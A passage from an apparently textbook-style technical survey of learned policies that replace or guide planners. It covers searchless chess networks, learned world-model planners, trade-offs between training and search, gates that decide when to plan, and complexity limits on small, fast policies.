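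Elo ratings express playing strength. A player rated 400 points above another should score about 91 percent of the points in their games. The table gives ratings against other programs on Lichess and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles that each player solved completely.

| Player | Rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2156 | 94.5% |
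| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2713 | 99.8% |

Against humans, the largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. They suggest several possible reasons why its rating against bots was almost 600 points lower. People tend to resign lost games, while bots play on and may be saved by a later mistake. Bots may also punish tactical errors more severely. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the more cautious description of master strength, because online ratings run well above those from in-person tournaments and nobody has tested such a network at slow time controls.

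The result cannot come from memorization alone. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle boards also appear in the training data. The share is 14.7 percent for boards in the test games, mostly from the opening, where people repeat the same moves. The weights are also too small to hold the training answers as a list. At four bytes each, 270 million weights take about 1.1 gigabytes, while 15.3 billion answers of seven bits each would take more than 13. The network is about as large as the tablebase for five pieces, but unlike the tablebase, it handles boards with any number of pieces and makes mistakes. These figures do not include tests on deliberately unusual positions, which are a harder check.

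Ruoss and colleagues found that a 9-million-parameter network solved 83.3 percent of puzzles when trained on the value of every legal move, against 65.7 percent when trained only on the best move. Most of the difference seems to come from the number of training examples, since each board has about thirty legal moves to value but only one best move. When they gave both methods the same number of examples, the advantage largely disappeared. Adding layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed helped only up to about 16 layers.

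The network could fail to make progress in winning positions because its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100 percent, regardless of its length. It could start a checkmate in five moves, then switch to another at the next turn. This resembles the robot that kept switching the fact q on and off, because each choice is correct but nothing makes successive choices fit together. Tablebases avoid the problem by storing a distance as well as a result. Ruoss and colleagues fixed it by consulting Stockfish whenever the five best moves all had predicted values above 99 percent, so the program that played on Lichess used some search.

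#### Working out the break-even point

The 8,864 days of engine time are about 766 million seconds. With roughly thirty legal moves at 50 milliseconds each, Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to choose a move in the same way. If the network's own running time and its training cost nothing, the break-even point is

766 million / 1.5 ≈ 510 million moves.

This is close to the number of boards in the training data because each board required one planner decision. At forty moves per game, the network would have to play almost 13 million games.

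The actual break-even point is higher. If the network took half a second per move, it would save only one second, and the break-even point would rise to 766 million moves. Ruoss and colleagues call their networks too slow to be practical, and training takes additional computer time. The comparison also favors the network by ignoring that its moves are worse. With a rating 414 points lower, it should score only about 8 percent against Stockfish, the engine whose evaluations it was trained on. Anyone satisfied with a rating of 2299 could give Stockfish much less time, so the network would save less on every move. The experiment was therefore a poor way to save computer time, but its purpose was to find out whether the approximation was possible. Searching with a learned evaluation can also recover some strength. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*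 (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network trained on ChessBench values rose from a rating of 2115 to 2593 as its search deepened from two half-moves to six.

### Imitating a search without being able to search

By 2026, the strongest chess network that plays without search was one from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero. The network learns from a tree search that explores many continuations and returns most often to the promising ones. It is trained to predict the share of the search's visits that went to each move. Miłosz and colleagues argue that this is the wrong training target for a network that plays without search, for two reasons.

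The best move can depend on who has to play the next one. A sacrifice may win if the attacker finds four exact replies and lose otherwise. It is a good choice for a program that will search again at every turn, but possibly a bad one for a network that will not. The network is trained on the share of visits each move received during the search, which is only an approximate guide to what a weaker player should do.

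The other reason is that a network without search can reach positions unlike those it was trained on. The training games come from players that search, and the network makes different mistakes, so its positions can move further and further from theirs over a whole game. This problem affects imitation learning in general. In the twenty-block example, one wrong move could produce arrangements that no planner would have created.

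Their remedy is to let the network play against itself without search and to train it on the results. Left alone, this kind of training tends to settle on a few favorite moves, and a move that the network no longer tries can never prove its worth. Miłosz and colleagues therefore add a penalty. If b(a) is the probability that the original network gave to move a, and π(a) is the current probability, the penalty is the sum over all legal moves of

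b(a) × log(b(a) / π(a)).

The penalty grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero for a move to which the original network gave a high probability. Moves to which it gave almost no probability contribute almost nothing, so the penalty does little to preserve them. The effect is clearest in long checkmates. Without any such penalty, the typical probability of playing out a complete checkmate in five moves fell to 7 percent of its original level, while with the penalty it rose above the original level.

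The improvement in play was small. After about two thousand training steps, the best version's rating had risen about 17 points from 2374, with a margin of error of 8. In a thousand games against the original network, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. The share of puzzles solved rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, and of checkmates in four from 77 to 81 percent. Miłosz and colleagues add that 17 points is the best result from many configurations, so luck probably accounts for part of it.

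The argument about imitation is convincing in principle, but these numbers do not show that imitation makes a searchless player much weaker. Either the original network lost little by copying a search, or a short period of extra training cannot recover the loss. The gains in puzzles came where the original network had already come close to choosing the right move. In 71 percent of the puzzles it failed, the right move was its second choice. Extra training made many of these moves the first choice, but recovered none to which the original network had given a probability below about 5 percent.

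In the same work, Miłosz and colleagues trained a comparison network only on puzzles. It solved 96.8 percent of them, more than any other version, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points. Most positions in a game contain no hidden winning move, so a network trained only to find such moves can play ordinary positions badly. High puzzle scores, such as the ChessBench network's 95.4 percent, are therefore weak evidence of strength in complete games.

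### Planners for learned world models

In chess, the planner has the exact rules, but a robot with a camera usually has to learn what its actions do. A *world model* is a network that predicts the result of an action. LeWorldModel (Maes et al., 2026) is a small one, with about 15 million parameters. It turns each camera image into a list of 192 numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

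Its standard planner uses the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). The planner draws 300 random action sequences, predicts where each would lead and keeps those that end closest to the goal. It then draws 300 new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process, for 30 rounds in total. With five prediction steps per sequence, one plan requires 45,000 runs of the prediction network.

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, replaced this search with a network of about 1.5 million parameters called GC-IDM (goal-conditioned inverse dynamics model). It takes the current latent state, the goal's latent state and the number of steps remaining, and outputs the next action. They trained it on recorded demonstrations by picking a moment in a recording, treating a state up to 50 steps later as the goal, and having the network predict the demonstrator's action at that moment.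 They present the method as amortized planning, but under the definition above it is closer to imitation, because the training used no answers from CEM.

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) still uses the world model when it plans. Its network proposes a plan of five blocks of actions, then corrects it three times by running it through the world model and comparing the predicted states with the goal. Including the first proposal, this takes 20 prediction steps instead of 45,000. LePlanner also learns without CEM's answers. It is trained to reduce the predicted distance to the goal. Because the world model is itself a network, the training procedure can calculate how a small change in each action would change that distance.

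Both groups used the same four simulated tasks: going through a doorway to a target (Two-Room), pushing a T-shaped block into position (Push-T), moving a jointed arm to a target (Reacher), and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube).

| Task | CEM | GC-IDM | LePlanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 84.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Push-T | 82.5% | 84.2% | 94% |
| Reacher | 70.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Cube | 67.0% | 98.7% | 82% |

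The first two columns come from Nguyen and colleagues, who ran 200 trials per task and repeated them with three training seeds. The last column comes from 50 trials per task, with a new plan after every block, so small differences between the columns mean little. When LePlanner carried out all five blocks before planning again, its success rate rose to 92 percent on Cube and fell to 88 percent on Push-T. Bansal and colleagues report 98 percent for Push-T in their abstract, but they explain in an appendix that they chose this figure from eleven sets of trials, which averaged 94.5 percent.

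GC-IDM cut the planning time per decision by a factor of 100 to 130. Whole trials ran only about 38 times faster on Two-Room and 8 times faster on Reacher, because reading the camera and simulating the world also take time. LePlanner was 3 to 49 times faster than CEM, depending on the task and on how often it planned.

The break-even point is far lower than in chess. Training GC-IDM takes about 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, on one graphics processor. On Two-Room, a trial took 10.5 seconds with CEM and 0.28 seconds with GC-IDM, which saves about 10.2 seconds. The network has therefore paid for itself after

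1,200 / 10.2 ≈ 118 trials,

fewer than Nguyen and colleagues ran to test it. The calculation leaves out the cost of recording the demonstrations and training the world model. CEM needs the world model too, but it has no use for the demonstrators' actions once that model exists.

### How a policy can beat its planner

A network that copied its planner perfectly would make the same decisions and perform equally well. Ruoss and colleagues consider it unlikely that a network trained with their method would significantly outperform its teacher. GC-IDM and LePlanner could outperform CEM because neither had CEM as a teacher and CEM's performance was some way below the best possible.

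More computing time would not have brought CEM level with GC-IDM on most of these tasks. Nguyen and colleagues tried twelve settings that differed in computing time by a factor of 500, and the best success rates were 86 percent on Two-Room, 76 percent on Reacher and 68 percent on Cube, all well below GC-IDM. CEM searches for actions that the world model predicts will end near the goal, and when the model is imperfect, a more thorough search can find its errors more reliably. The demonstrations record actions that actually led from one state to the other. Longer search did help on Push-T, where the best setting reached 90 percent, above GC-IDM's 84.2 percent, but took 35 times as much computing time.

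Nguyen and colleagues also attribute GC-IDM's success to more frequent observation. GC-IDM observes its environment before every action, so it can correct each error with the next action, whereas CEM by default carries out 25 actions between observations. With such frequent correction, a roughly correct direction is enough at each step, which helps explain how GC-IDM succeeded in every Two-Room trial even though its predictions accounted for only about 20 percent of the variation in the demonstrators' actions.

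But frequent observation is not enough for CEM itself. Bansal and colleagues found that its success rate on Push-T was 90 percent when it carried out all five blocks of a plan and only 34 percent when it planned again after each block. They call the likely cause horizon-reset procrastination. The planner measures only the distance to the goal at the end of a five-block plan, so if the goal is one block away, a plan that wanders for four blocks and arrives in the fifth scores as well as one that arrives in the first and stays there. After the first block, the planner makes another five-block plan, and the arrival moves back again.

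LePlanner's training removes this incentive. When the goal comes from a state q blocks later in a recording, the error is the predicted distance to the goal after q blocks plus half the average distance over the remaining blocks. To keep the error low, the plan must reach the goal within q blocks and stay there. The network never receives q, so it has to estimate from the images how soon it can arrive. LePlanner's advantage over CEM comes partly from this better-defined objective, which a search planner could presumably use too.

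A planner can also be limited by the kind of plan it considers. Huh gives an example in which a simulated vehicle must dock and can use power to make its next position measurement more accurate. A common type of planner chooses a fixed sequence of future actions, then chooses a new sequence after every observation. Better information can't change any later action within a fixed sequence, so the planner calculates no benefit from a more accurate measurement and never uses power on it. Replanning at every step doesn't fix this, because each new sequence also leaves out any response to later observations. The vehicle docked in about 36 percent of trials with this planner, and in about 83 percent with Huh's stored policies, in which later actions depend on later observations.

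Huh builds these policies backwards in time, much as a programmer builds a tablebase. The method starts with a simple policy trained in simulation. For the last decision, it samples states, estimates how the expected cost would change with a slightly different action, and adjusts the action accordingly. It keeps the new action only if separate simulations show a lower cost. Then it fits a formula to the adjusted actions and moves to the preceding decision, using the policies already built for later decisions to simulate the rest of the task.

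He compared the results with a slower planner that does take future observations into account. Lower costs are better:

| Task | Planner at run time | Stored policy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering in wind | 1.653 | 1.656 |
| Docking | 0.836 | 0.822 |
| Docking with noisy late measurements | 3.954 | 4.025 |
| Robot arm with two joints | 6.290 | 6.678 |

The planner took 0.7 to 2.7 seconds per decision, and the stored policies took a few millionths of a second. However, Huh measured them on different machines and warns against reading the ratios as speedups of the algorithm. In ordinary docking, the stored policy did slightly better than the planner, which had a limited budget and could consider only simple rules for its future actions. On the robot arm, the stored policy did clearly worse than the planner.

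Huh also trained policies directly on the planner's answers, which is amortized planning in the strict sense. With equally flexible formulas, these policies performed about as well as the ones built backwards on the steering task and slightly worse on most of the other tasks. The main difference was in preparation time. On the robot arm, running the planner on the sampled states and fitting the policy took 83 seconds, while the backward method took 9. For ordinary docking, the times were 313 and 5 seconds. These times exclude training the model and the starting policy, which the two methods share.

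Much of the remaining gap between the two methods came from how the answers were stored, since more flexible formulas reduced it by about 60 percent on the arm and in ordinary docking. In a simplified docking problem with a known optimal solution, the backward method closed only about 54 percent of the cost gap between the starting policy and the optimum. For the final decision, the adjusted actions at the sampled states were almost optimal, and the loss came when Huh fitted a formula to them. Replacing that formula with the exact answer lowered the cost of the whole policy.

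## Combining stored responses with planning at run time

An agent can also store responses for some situations and plan in the rest. Nils Nilsson proposed such a design in 1989, using *action nets*, which are circuits of stored reactions. The agent acts at once if its net has a reaction for the situation, and otherwise the net selects the action "plan", which starts a planner.

Ginsberg agreed that this was a way around the inflexibility of stored reactions, but he thought it left little for them to do. An agent that never plans at run time needs a universal plan that covers every situation, and that plan becomes too large. If the agent does plan at run time, the stored part only holds plans the agent already has, and the planner still does the difficult work. Action nets would then be a way of compressing data, and Ginsberg wanted evidence that agents would have enough ready-made plans to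 need compression. The only result he knew of came from Schoppers's doctoral thesis, where a decision tree cut the time for finding the right stored plan by about 30 percent. Ginsberg was unimpressed, because he expected agents to spend most of their time on situations with no stored plan.

### The average cost of a decision

Schoppers answered that stored reactions act as a cache, a store of answers that a program is likely to need again. A cache doesn't have to contain everything to be useful, and Schoppers claimed only that it reduces the *average* time needed to select a response. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg accepted the distinction between plans that specify an action for every situation and plans that cover some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning.

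A short calculation shows how much a cache can save. Let h be the share of decisions for which the store has an answer, s the time to look one up, and p the time to plan. The agent always looks first, so its average time per decision is

s + (1 − h) × p.

Suppose a look-up takes 1 millisecond and planning takes 1,000.

| Share of familiar situations | Average time per decision |
|---|---|
| none | 1,001 ms |
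| 90% | 101 ms |
| 99% | 11 ms |
| 99.9% | 2 ms |

When 99 percent of situations are familiar, the planner still accounts for 10 of the average 11 milliseconds, so Ginsberg was right that planning takes most of the time. Making the look-up 30 percent faster would only reduce the average to 10.7 milliseconds. But the store is not superfluous, because it makes the agent about 90 times faster than the planner alone.

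The slowest decisions take 1,001 milliseconds, which is much longer than the average and slightly longer than without the store. A robot that has to react within a tenth of a second would be late once in every hundred decisions, always in an unfamiliar situation.

The calculation also takes h as given, although h depends on how unevenly situations occur. If a workshop robot meets the same thousand arrangements 99 percent of the time, a thousand entries are enough. If it faces random arrangements of twenty blocks, a billion entries would include the right one about three times in a trillion. Chess lies in between, since a plain list of the 530 million boards in the ChessBench training data would have covered about one in seven of the boards in the test games.

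Entries that each cover many situations help more. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) reports that universal plans for the blocks world grow only as the cube of the number of blocks if their rules contain variables that can stand for any block. Nilsson later had his robot programs build their circuits at run time, so the circuits did not have to cover every contingency of every possible run.

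An agent with a cache and a planner is small but not always fast, so it is consistent with the theorem of Jonsson and Backstrom, which rules out complete policies that are both small and fast.

### How a network guides a search

A learned policy can do more than replace the planner in familiar situations. It can also steer the planner's search toward promising actions. The network in AlphaZero has two outputs for each board position. One is a policy, which gives every legal move a probability, and the other is a value, which estimates how the game will end. *Monte Carlo tree search* uses both to build a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time:

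1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in the tree, choosing the move with the highest score at each position.
2. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it once.
3. It includes the new value in the average of every move on the path, reversing it for the opponent's moves.
4. After a set number of simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

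The usual score of a move is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found after the move, P is its probability under the policy, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favors moves that have turned out well, and the second favors moves that the policy recommends and the search has rarely tried.

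Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 80 percent and move B 20 percent, but the positions after A turn out to be worth 0.3 on average and those after B 0.6, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. With c = 1, the search starts with A, but after 16 simulations it has tried both moves about equally often. After 400, it has tried A about 50 times and B about 350 times. The scores are then almost equal, at 0.3 + 0.8 × 20/51 = 0.614 for A and 0.6 + 0.2 × 20/351 = 0.611 for B. The program plays B, although the policy alone would have chosen A.

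When AlphaZero plays against itself, it then uses the same numbers to retrain its network. Training shifts the policy toward each move's share of the simulations, in this example from 80 and 20 percent toward 12.5 and 87.5 percent, and shifts the value toward the actual result of the game. The next search starts from a better policy and can use its simulations to make finer distinctions. In this way, the network can progress from random to superhuman play without any human games.

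### What search adds in chess

Ruoss and colleagues measured the effect of search in a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. Two of the networks, AlphaZero's and Leela Chess Zero's, played both with and without search. Without search, a player using only the policy picks the most probable move, while one using only the value compares the positions its legal moves lead to.

| Player | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
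|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, rating | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, rating | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela Chess Zero, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Search raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 points over its policy alone, and Leela's by 566. With gaps that large, the versions with search should score about 98 and 96 percent of the points in games against their policies alone. Looking one move ahead with the value network accounts for 215 and 126 of the rating points gained. Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing different engines too closely, because they differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive. Those differences matter less here because each comparison uses the same network with and without search.

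A program's strength also depends on how it divides its time. Stockfish reached 2711 in the same tournament when it spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move. When it had 1.5 seconds per position, roughly the same total, it could spend more time on the promising moves, and it reached 2935.

### Exchanging training for search

If both training and search make a program stronger, a designer can ask how much of one it takes to replace a given amount of the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) was the first paper to measure this trade-off, using the game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple and work on a board of any size.

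Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 copies during training and calculated their Elo ratings from games between them. He set the rating for perfect play at zero, using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

During training, every search had 64 nodes, or positions in the tree. Jones then took finished networks for the 9×9 board and varied only the search they used in play, from 1 node to 512, to find which combinations of training and search reached the same rating. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the *test-time compute* (the computation spent on decisions after training) needed for a given rating about fifteenfold, until the search was down to a single node.

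Jones had thought test-time compute was much cheaper than training compute, so he was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search only has to improve one decision, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions that may come up.

The rate may look like a bargain for training, but it concerns proportions, and the quantities differ enormously. Suppose an agent took 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations to train and uses 10⁹ per move. Ten times as much training costs another 9 × 10¹⁶ operations and saves 14/15 of each search, so it pays off after

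9 × 10¹⁶ / (0.93 × 10⁹) ≈ 96 million moves.

An agent that will play fewer moves should search.

The exchange does not remove exponential growth either. The training compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. Training took just under three hours on one graphics processor at 9×9. If the trend continued, it would take most of a year at 13×13 and roughly 90,000 years at 19×19.

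*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a curve to the ratings of one of Jones's networks with smaller searches and accurately predicts its rating with larger ones. It reanalyzes the old games, so it does not test the exchange rate elsewhere. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago and found that ratings again rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. They calculate that the original AlphaZero might have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to a hundred times larger, but caution that their rule may not hold for games as different as chess and Go. A larger network also makes every node of the search slower, so a smaller one can be better when moves have a time limit. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) still relies on Jones for the trade between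 training and search. The factor of fifteen is therefore best read as a result about small networks on a 9×9 Hex board.

### Learning how long to think

A fixed search budget gives every decision the same amount of planning. A *gate* is a component that sets the amount for each decision separately. The ChessBench program's rule for consulting Stockfish was a simple hand-written gate. A gate has to be fast, because otherwise running it takes up the time it saves on planning.

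Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained a gate to set planning time in games that continue while the agent plans. Their planner is an AlphaZero-style tree search whose network is no longer trained. Before each decision, the gate selects a budget of one to four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. If it selects four, the network's policy plays the next three frames without search, taking about two milliseconds each time, and the agent plays the planned action in the fourth. The search includes those three actions in its simulations, so it plans for the state in which the planned action will be played.

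The gate receives the game state and the planner network's internal features and value estimate. Reinforcement learning adjusts the gate to raise the score, with no separate penalty for planning. Delay lowers the score only because the ghosts in Pac-Man keep moving and the pieces in Tetris keep falling.

The experiments also included timed versions of Hex and Go, in which the board doesn't change while a player plans, but each simulation uses some of that player's time. A player who ran out of time had to continue with a fast fallback policy. The table's figures for these two games are expected scores against other players, where 1 would mean winning every game.

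| Game | Best fixed budget | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2149 | 2370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, every budget works out at 32 simulations per frame, so the gate's gains came from choosing when to use several frames of computation for one decision, not from extra computation. In Tetris, the best fixed budget was three frames, but the gate never used it. It chose one frame on nearly empty boards and mostly two or four on crowded ones.

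Muppidi and colleagues summarize the pattern as deeper planning in dangerous or constrained states. That fits Tetris and Snake, but in Pac-Man the gate chose its longest plans when the nearest ghost was far away and reacted immediately when one was close. A nearby ghost makes the decision more important but leaves no time for planning. A gate therefore has to account for both the benefit of planning and what will happen while the agent plans.

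The gate also worked without retraining when the game ran on one graphics processor and the planner on another. At nine frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation. On the slowest of three types of processor, plans began to miss their deadlines at the highest frame rates. A greater obstacle to using the method outside games is that the planner needs a perfect simulator to predict where its quick actions will lead. If the prediction is wrong, the planned action is carried out in a situation it was not meant for. The gate also can't cut a plan short once it has chosen a budget.

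### Calling the planner in unfamiliar states

*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) describes a gate that comes closer to Nilsson's "plan" action. A small network trained to imitate a planner controls simulated robots, and the gate calls the planner when the current state looks unfamiliar. The planner, from an existing system, TD-MPC2, samples hundreds of action sequences and evaluates them with a learned world model.

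To measure familiarity, Goh and colleagues let the small network control the robot and record the latent states it passes through. The gate then calculates how far a new state lies from their average, relative to their usual spread. For a single number with average m and standard deviation d, the score would be ((z − m)/d)². A reading of 16 scores 9 if the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2. For a list of numbers, the score is

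(z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m),

where the matrix Σ records how much each number varies and how they vary together. The network acts if the score is below a threshold, and the planner acts if it is above. A high threshold means fewer calls to the planner.

The costs fit the earlier formula closely. On the faster of the two processors they used, the gate took about 0.2 milliseconds, the network 0.4 and the planner 26. Reading the state and simulating the robot added just under 2. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of familiar scores, the planner handled 33 percent of the steps on that processor, which gives

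0.2 + 0.33 × 26 + 0.67 × 0.4 + 1.8 ≈ 10.9 milliseconds,

the same as the measured average. The planner alone took 27.9.

Goh and colleagues tested the design on 103 tasks from four collections. The first results column shows average reward, and the others show the percentage of successful trials.

| Controller | DMControl | Meta-World | MyoSuite | ManiSkill2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 820 | 84% | 40% | 65% |
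| Network alone | 623 | 87% | 35% | 19% |
| Gate, 90th percentile | 785 | 85% | 37% | 32% |
| Gate, 99th percentile | 650 | 85% | 28% | 20% |

On DMControl, a collection of movement and manipulation tasks, the gate at the 90th percentile kept 96 percent of the planner's reward and was about four times as fast. On Meta-World, the network alone did as well as the planner, so the gate had no lost performance to recover. The results for ManiSkill2 are very uncertain, with margins of error of around 40 points or more.

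The gate did better than planning at fixed intervals on DMControl, but not on MyoSuite, which simulates muscles and joints. On DMControl, the gate scored 785, while a controller that planned at every fifth step took as long and scored 743. On MyoSuite, planning at every tenth step achieved 40 percent success and took 6.6 milliseconds per step. The gate called the planner on about 60 percent of steps, took 22.6 milliseconds per step and succeeded slightly less often.

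The share of familiar states also changes with the environment. Goh and colleagues disturbed the robots with noisy sensors and motors, sudden pushes, steady forces and altered gravity, all at once. At the 90th percentile, the planner's share of the steps rose from 18 to 45 percent on DMControl, and the time per step doubled. The gate still scored 586, close to the planner's 616 and far above the network's 405. A designer who relies on the average time measured in calm conditions will therefore underestimate how long the controller takes in difficult ones.

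### When the gate is wrong

A needless call to the planner wastes 26 milliseconds, but a missed call can waste much more time. If the gate wrongly relies on the network once in a thousand decisions, and each mistake takes ten seconds to repair, mistakes add an average of 10 milliseconds per decision, almost doubling the average time calculated above. Averages do not describe irreversible mistakes well.

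A state's familiarity is also only a rough guide to whether the network will act correctly. The best action can be obvious even in an unusual state, which may be why the gate called the planner so often on MyoSuite for so little benefit. The network can also consistently handle a familiar state badly. On ManiSkill2, the gate called the planner on only 13 percent of the steps, and the success rate fell to half the planner's. This may be partly because this version of the gate counts every state the network visited as familiar, including those that led to failure.

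Goh and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, under which a state counts as familiar only if the network earned at least as much reward there as the planner did on average at the same point in the task. This saved time on Meta-World and MyoSuite with similar success rates, but showed no clear improvement on ManiSkill2.

Even a good measure of familiarity may detect a problem too late. Goh and colleagues point out that their gate detects an unusual state only after the robot has reached it, when recovery may no longer be possible. In a 3SAT world, the fatal step is setting one variable wrongly, and the state before that step can look entirely ordinary. The planner may not help much, because its world model is also learned and may be less accurate in unfamiliar states. On DMControl, the disturbances reduced the planner's reward by 25 percent and the network's by 35 percent.

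A perfect gate could be as hard to store as a universal plan, because it must output yes or no for every state, and Ginsberg's count of circuits applies even to policies with a single yes-or-no output. He had raised the same difficulty about Nilsson's proposal, arguing that an agent can recognize the states where its stored plan is inadequate only if those states are explicitly labeled. A familiarity score is a compact substitute for those labels, but it works only to the extent that the network's mistakes occur in unusual states.

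## What generalization can and cannot do about size

A table is useless in a state that it does not list, while a network gives an output for every state and is often right in states that nobody planned for. The rule that a complete policy must be large or slow still applies to networks, but it covers fewer cases than its wording suggests.

### Why networks are no exception

The argument has three premises:

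1. In some families of planning problems, such as the 3SAT worlds, no complete policy is both small and fast, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.
2. A network is a small and fast policy if its weights take up a polynomial amount of memory and each decision takes a polynomial number of forward passes.
3. Training is preparation at compile time, and the theorem behind the first premise allows unlimited preparation.

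It follows that no training method, however expensive, can produce a small and fast network that succeeds in every solvable state of those families.

Jonsson and Backstrom do not mention neural networks, so the second premise needs a separate argument. A forward pass consists of additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations on numbers of limited length, and an ordinary program can carry these out in polynomial time. Engineers store weights in 32 bits or fewer. This limit matters because a weight with unlimited precision could hold a whole table in its digits. Choosing actions at random does not help. If a randomized network reached the goal from every solvable state with a probability of at least one half, a method that Leonard Adleman published in 1978 could replace its random choices with a fixed list of polynomial length.

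Training selects one function from those a network can compute under some setting of its weights. If the network generalizes well, a limited number of examples is enough to select a good function, but the examples don't add functions to that set. Ginsberg's counting argument shows that the set contains only a tiny fraction of all possible policies. A network with 270 million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power 8.64 billion possible settings, so it can compute at most that many policies. With 34 yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, there are 2 to the power 17.2 billion policies. If a network of this size learns a good policy from a million examples, that policy already had a compact form before training began.

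The theorem is about growth, so it does not rule out a network that solves every 3SAT puzzle with twenty variables. But as the number of variables increases, either the network's size or its running time must eventually outgrow every polynomial.

### Where the conclusion does not apply

Many planning problems do not belong to a hard family. The two-line rule for the blocks world reaches every fully specified goal with any number of blocks, and a network only has to approximate something like it. But training may not find a short rule even if one exists. If no training example has more than ten blocks, a rule that works only for up to ten can agree on every example with one that works for any number.

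A designer can also accept longer plans, which helps in the blocks world but not in the 3SAT worlds, where reaching the goal at all is hard.

Another possible concession is to let the policy fail in rare states. Whether a small, fast network can keep its failures rare depends on the problem and on which states occur. The random 3SAT puzzles that are hardest for known methods cluster at about 4.3 clauses per variable. A network could do very well on puzzles with two clauses per variable, most of which are easy, and badly on the hard ones. In some worlds, almost every state may be hard. For example, a small, fast policy for finding the secret key to an encrypted message fails almost everywhere if the cipher is as strong as its designers hope.

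The remaining option is to spend more time on each decision, by searching or by running the network repeatedly. For a complete policy in a hard family, the extra time must grow faster than any polynomial in the worst case. Many actual instances need far less time, and the learned policies with search described below depend on that.

### Parity and the number of steps in a row

A network can also fail at an easy problem because it has too few layers. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, describe a world whose state is a row of n bits. At each step, the agent picks two positions and flips the bits there. It may pick the same position twice, which changes nothing. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that starts with all bits at 0, and it has n steps in total.

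Take four bits. From 0110, the agent can flip the two middle bits and reach 0000 in one move. From 1011, it can never get there. Every move raises or lowers the number of ones by two or leaves it the same, so three ones can become one but never zero. The *value* of a state is the total reward that the best possible play earns from it:

| Ones in the state | Number of states | Value |
|---|---|---|
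| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 8 | 0 |

A circuit can predict one step of this world with the same few layers for any n. Each new bit depends only on the old bit and on whether the action specifies its position, so the circuit can compute all the new bits at once. The value depends on every bit, because it is positive exactly when the number of ones is even, a property called *parity*.

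Suppose a circuit has AND and OR gates that accept any number of inputs, and each input can be a bit or its opposite. With two layers, the circuit can have one AND gate for each even state and an OR gate that combines them. Every AND gate must take every bit as input, because flipping any single bit changes the answer. Each AND gate therefore outputs 1 for just one state, and the circuit needs 8 AND gates for four bits, 512 for ten and about 550 billion for forty. Extra layers reduce these numbers, but mathematicians proved in the 1980s that with any fixed number of layers, the size still grows exponentially in some root of n, the number of bits.

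The difficulty disappears if the number of layers can grow slightly with n. For example, we can find the parity of 1011 by splitting it into 10 and 11. The first pair has an odd number of ones and the second an even number, so the total is odd. This takes three comparisons in two rounds. For 1,024 bits, it takes 1,023 comparisons in ten rounds. The total work is small, but some of it has to happen in sequence, which is the obstacle for a shallow circuit. The obstacle in the 3SAT worlds is much greater, because additional layers do not help there unless their number grows faster than any polynomial.

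The example also shows that acting well can be easier than predicting success. An agent that always flips the two leftmost 1s, and names the same position twice when there are fewer than two, plays optimally from every state. A circuit with a few layers and polynomial size can compute this policy. Parity is needed only to predict whether the agent will ever earn a reward.

The same is true of the broader family for which Zhu and colleagues prove their main theorems. In this family, the agent must turn a row of bits into a target pattern while a counter points at one position at a time. The optimal policy flips the current bit if it is wrong and otherwise advances the counter. The value depends on the total number of wrong bits, which a polynomial-size circuit with a fixed number of layers cannot compute. These results therefore matter more for networks that predict values, as the best ChessBench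 networks do, than for networks that output an action directly.

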